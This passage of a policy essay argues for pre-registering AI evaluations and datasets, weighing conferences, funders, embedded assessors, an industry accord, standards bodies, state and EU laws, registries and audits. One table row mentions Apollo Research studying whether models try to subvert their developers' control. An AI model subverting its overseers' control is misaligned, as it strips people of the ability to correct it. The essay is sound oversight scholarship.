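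*Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a way to register tests of a system that its developers keep improving. The developers treated every case they had already seen as practice material. Before the formal test, they fixed the dataset, scoring rules and stopping conditions, limited how many times they could modify the system, and kept every failed attempt. After seeing the formal dataset, they could not tune a later version on it and call the result independent confirmation.

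Under this approach, the key date is when anyone on the team first sees a result from the reserved questions. This works for a model in continuous training, but it uses up questions. A company that releases a model every month would need a new reserved set each time, or an outside tester who never shows the company the questions or detailed results.

Short deadlines make registered reports less practical, because the evaluator has to wait for reviewers to approve the plan. They are a weak reason not to register a routine test, since the developer could register a standing plan once and add a line for each new model.

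Results also go out of date much faster than in medicine. Horton and colleagues first ran their experiments on GPT-3 models, which they now describe as "woefully out-of-date". Registering a test in advance and reporting it in full won't make its result apply to next year's model, so an entry should state which version the result covers and when the developer will repeat the test.

### Weak measures and badges

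Another objection, which applies to psychology as much as to AI, is that committing to a test in advance adds little if the theory is so vague that almost any result would fit it. AI evaluators often face this problem with concepts such as deception or sycophancy, which they can measure in many ways. Gringras registered a set of questions meant to measure sycophancy, but they turned out to test factual knowledge, and no plan could have made them measure sycophancy.

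Vaccaro considers a related objection, that any single registered configuration is arbitrary, and replies that researchers can register a set of configurations and a rule for combining the results, such as reporting the worst one. Reporting the worst result seems sensible for safety, but chance would then exaggerate the danger. In the example with ten tests of 100 requests each and a true rate of 5%, the highest measured rate would average about 8.6%. The evaluator should report all ten results and ideally retest the worst configuration with new requests.

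These replies don't fully answer the objection. Registration makes a poor measure easier to recognise, because the evaluator has to write down what the score should mean before seeing it. Improving the measure is separate work, and a developer with limited time may do more good by checking that the questions test the right thing than by writing a detailed plan for using them.

Registration can also become a way to gain prestige. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* predicts that once researchers are rewarded for pre-registering, they will start to register after they know the results. It predicts that some of this will be fraud that is easy to conceal, but that other forms of late registration will be more common. Vaccaro suggests just such a reward for registering, a separate conference track for registered studies. Yamada would instead make registration compulsory, so that it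 brought no prestige.

Making registration mandatory would remove its prestige, but companies would still want reassuring results. The prediction is also plausible because many authors who had registered late wrongly told *The BMJ* that they had registered on time. An AI company would have even less reason to be careful if it could write "pre-registered" in a system card without anyone reading the plan.

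## Who could require registration of AI evaluations and datasets?

Medical researchers began registering trials in large numbers after leading journals refused to publish unregistered ones. AI developers don't depend on journals in this way. A company can publish its own system card on its website and release the model the same day. To get developers to register their evaluations, an organization has to control something else developers need, such as customers' business, an outside endorsement or legal access to a market.

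### Conferences and funders

Conferences come closest to having the journals' power. NeurIPS already rejects papers submitted without its checklist, so it could also require a link to a dated plan and the number of configurations the authors tried. For a paper introducing preference data or an RL environment, it could require a datasheet or the grader's error rates. Such rules would cover academics and the makers of many public benchmarks, but a company whose paper was rejected could still post it online, and system cards are never submitted to conferences.

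A conference also sees a paper only after the experiments are over, when it can reject a late registration but nobody can fix it. Funders can act earlier because they pay before the work starts. A funder of alignment research could make the first payment when the team deposits its plan and hold back the last until the team posts its results. US health agencies can similarly withhold money from grant holders who don't report their trials. But the leading developers pay for their own evaluations, so a funder's rule would mainly affect universities and non-profits.

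### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with access to a company's records can see tests that never appeared in a system card. Their contract with the company determines whether the public learns about those tests.

The contracts used to restrict what testers could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts that required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing and made anything they produced with an unreleased model confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depended on the results. But the excerpts don't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing approval, so a tester had no clear right to publish a disappointing result.

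Newer agreements give evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. The six-member team works in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require it to redact certain sensitive findings. When METR published two assessments that November, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Under an older agreement, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review.

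OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. Three other sources describe the terms of their work: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the announcements at length.

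| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Chooses its own priorities within that run; can sample saved versions of the model and records of its training |
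| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks; controls its own report, but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

Critics told NPR that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce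 itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to registration, because Transluce will compare what OpenAI tests with what the company needs to know. It will see safety documents and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. However, it will review only "select" evaluations, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce could find serious flaws in the evaluations it sees and still not know how many others OpenAI ran.

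A complete list of evaluations would make this much easier to check. Suppose a developer ran 400 evaluations and left 40 unfavourable ones out of its system card. An assessor who drew 30 at random from the full list would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the omitted ones. If the developer chose the 30, the assessor might see none of the omitted ones. The check works only if the list is complete, and a developer may not have such a list ready. Anthropic's search for security incidents suggests this, because it at first missed a whole set of tests.

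Assessors are already cleared to see confidential material, so they could also be the trusted outsiders who read sealed plans before a test. None of the published terms gives them this role.

An assessor can't insist on it either, because the company decides whom to let in. But the assessor can embarrass the company by reporting its refusals. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI won't formally confirm something that Apollo Research learned from an employee, Apollo may be unable to publish the information, but it can say that OpenAI refused. Under terms like these, an assessor would publicly report a company's refusal to hand over a list of its evaluations.

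### Companies acting together

The medical journals announced their rule jointly, which made it harder for authors to avoid it by submitting to a rival journal. AI developers could now do something similar through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members.

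Each company has since agreed to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

These commitments don't include registering evaluations. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could add a rule requiring each company to deposit a plan for every evaluation it intends to cite in a model release. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can penalise a company for leaving it, whereas the journals could reject a paper. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

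### Standards bodies

A rule requiring evaluations to be registered also needs a definition of an adequate entry. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results. NIST's standards are voluntary, and it cannot fine a developer that ignores them. Developers would have to follow the guide only if a law, a government contract or an insurer required it. To support registration, NIST would need to add a template for the evaluation plan and say when the developer must file it.

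The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on the conditions under which outside evaluators work, and Transluce will use it to document its own conditions at OpenAI. AEF-1 is a reporting guideline for the relationship between evaluator and company, and it could easily include an item on whether the evaluator saw a full list of tests.

Cotra worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is a good reason not to write particular benchmarks into a standard, because developers would be stuck with tests that may soon look naive. It is a weaker objection to registration, which leaves the choice of method to the evaluator and requires only a dated record of it. If anything, readers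 need that record more when methods are unsettled, because an evaluator can then choose among more defensible methods after seeing the results.

### What the laws require

Lawmakers can require registration even from companies that would ignore such a rule from anyone else. Recent laws mostly require developers to describe their general approach in advance and report on it later, which is much less than requiring a plan for each test.

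| Law or code | Plan in advance | List of all evaluations run | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A general framework, not a plan for each test | No | Summary of risk assessments and results when a new model is released |
| New York, RAISE Act | A general framework | No | Reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A general framework | Depends on what auditors ask for | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
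| EU code of practice | A general framework, with levels of risk defined in advance | No | A detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise the assessments they made under the framework, give the results and say how far outsiders were involved. A developer could still test a model under twenty configurations and summarise only one. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover extreme cases of this, but the state's attorney general would first have to learn that the other tests existed.

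SB 53 also allows a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to register every evaluation it relies on for a release, California could enforce that promise without a new law, though the risk of a penalty also gives the company a reason not to make it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will register as companies, much as a drug manufacturer registers its factory, and registering will not create a record of their tests. The state could create that record by asking each registered developer to list its evaluations.

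The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor who asked for the full list of evaluations and sampled from it could detect omissions that readers of a system card would miss. If the auditor checks only that the company has published the right documents, selective reporting could continue.

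Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. The developer has to define in advance what level of risk it would accept, then send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. The report must describe the evaluations and include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling helps prevent a developer from choosing flattering examples, but the developer could still report only flattering evaluations, so the code would need to require a list of those it ran and left out. Most of the report stays with the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

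### Laws on training data

California and the EU also require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Under California's AB 2013, developers of generative AI must describe their datasets' sources, approximate size and purpose, and say whether they cleaned the data or used synthetic data. The EU's template covers every stage of training, including the later stages that shape a model's behaviour.

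Lawmakers designed these duties largely with copyright and privacy in mind. A company could comply with both laws by saying that it bought human preference judgments from a vendor, without saying who made the judgments, what instructions the annotators received or which annotators it excluded. The summaries are due by the time the model is released, long after those choices. Lawmakers could require some of the missing information by adding the main datasheet items for preference data, and the grader's identity and error rates for RL environments. Neither law requires a plan before the data are collected. If lawmakers added that requirement, they could reasonably limit it to datasets that a company presents as evidence of what people want.

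### Proposals for a national registry

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that governments keep a central database of frontier models. Developers would enter each model before public release, giving its size, computing power, training data, security measures and "the mechanism and results of any model evaluations" they had conducted. They would confirm or update the entry twice a year. The registry would not require a licence or set safety standards.

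The proposal draws on registries in other industries. The FDA registers food facilities and medical devices, and the EU's REACH regulation requires companies to register, and submit safety data for, any chemical they manufacture or import in quantities above one tonne a year.

McKernon and colleagues suggest fining developers a percentage of their turnover if they don't comply, but they put more weight on a rule that businesses may use only registered models. This rule is the closest equivalent to the journals' condition, because a company that didn't register its models would lose customers as well as risk a fine. The rule would have less effect on models that developers use only internally.

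A developer that makes its entry just before release has already seen its test results, so its evaluations would be registered retrospectively. This weakens the proposal as a remedy for selective reporting. The government could fix this by opening the entry earlier, for example when training begins, and having the developer add each evaluation plan before the test and each result afterwards. ClinicalTrials.gov already works in stages like this. The regulator would also need to make clear that "any" evaluations means all of them, including those that went badly.

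*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), proposes giving different information to different readers. Governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs, including how the developer collects and filters data, what human feedback it uses and what its reward functions are. Safety evaluation results would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. Of these proposals, only this one would give anyone information about alignment data before training. It depends on governments having staff who can understand the reports and keep them secure.

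In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want the law to make developers list the assumptions that connect a test to a claim of safety, justify them and submit them to outside experts. Suppose a developer argues that a model can't help build a weapon because it failed a set of laboratory questions. The developer is assuming that nobody could build the weapon without the knowledge those questions test, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. If the experts found such assumptions inadequately justified, development would have to stop.

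A registered plan could include the same list, which would help with tests that measure the wrong thing. The rule about stopping is far more demanding. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, particularly for AI systems acting on their own, so a strict regulator might halt most frontier development. A legislature could adopt the list without that rule.

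### Proposals for audits

Registries depend on developers telling the truth, which is the main argument for auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They propose that independent experts with access to confidential records check companies' safety claims and practices as a whole. These experts would choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's.

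They define four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. The second involves more access and less reliance on what the company says, and they want the leading companies to reach it soon. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. For some time, then, auditors will probably have to take a developer's word that a list of evaluations is complete, apart from any spot checks they can make.

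Auditors have incentives too, since a company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Several of these researchers work for organisations that already assess AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Those organisations would benefit from more demand for audits, although the proposed safeguards would also restrict them.

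### Objections to a mandate

If a developer relies on 40 evaluations for a release and each entry takes three hours, registration takes 120 hours, or about three weeks' work for one person. That is a small burden for a company with $500 million in revenue but a larger one for a university group or a start-up, which is a good reason to keep revenue thresholds like New York's. Software could fill in part of each entry, as it does for the cards that Reuel and colleagues designed, by copying the model version, prompt and settings from the test's files.

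The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It redacted evidence from METR's November assessment because it was commercially sensitive. A government registry containing every developer's test questions would also attract spies. Sealed plans would reduce the danger, and an auditor could read them in full on the company's premises.

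A mandate might also discourage testing. A company that has to disclose every worrying result may prefer not to look for any, especially if its competitors aren't looking either. Letting developers label runs as exploratory in advance, and report only how many there were, would reduce this pressure. Regulators could also refuse to treat the absence of a test as evidence of safety, which is part of what Barnett and Thiergart propose.

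Finally, companies may comply on paper only. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise", and their concern is reasonable because the FDA has rarely gone beyond warning sponsors who don't report their trials. A legislature could require auditors to draw a random sample of registered evaluations each year, compare the plans with the published results and name the developer when they don't match. Checking 30 evaluations would take an auditor 30 to 210 hours per developer, based on the one to seven hours that the COMPare team spent on each trial.
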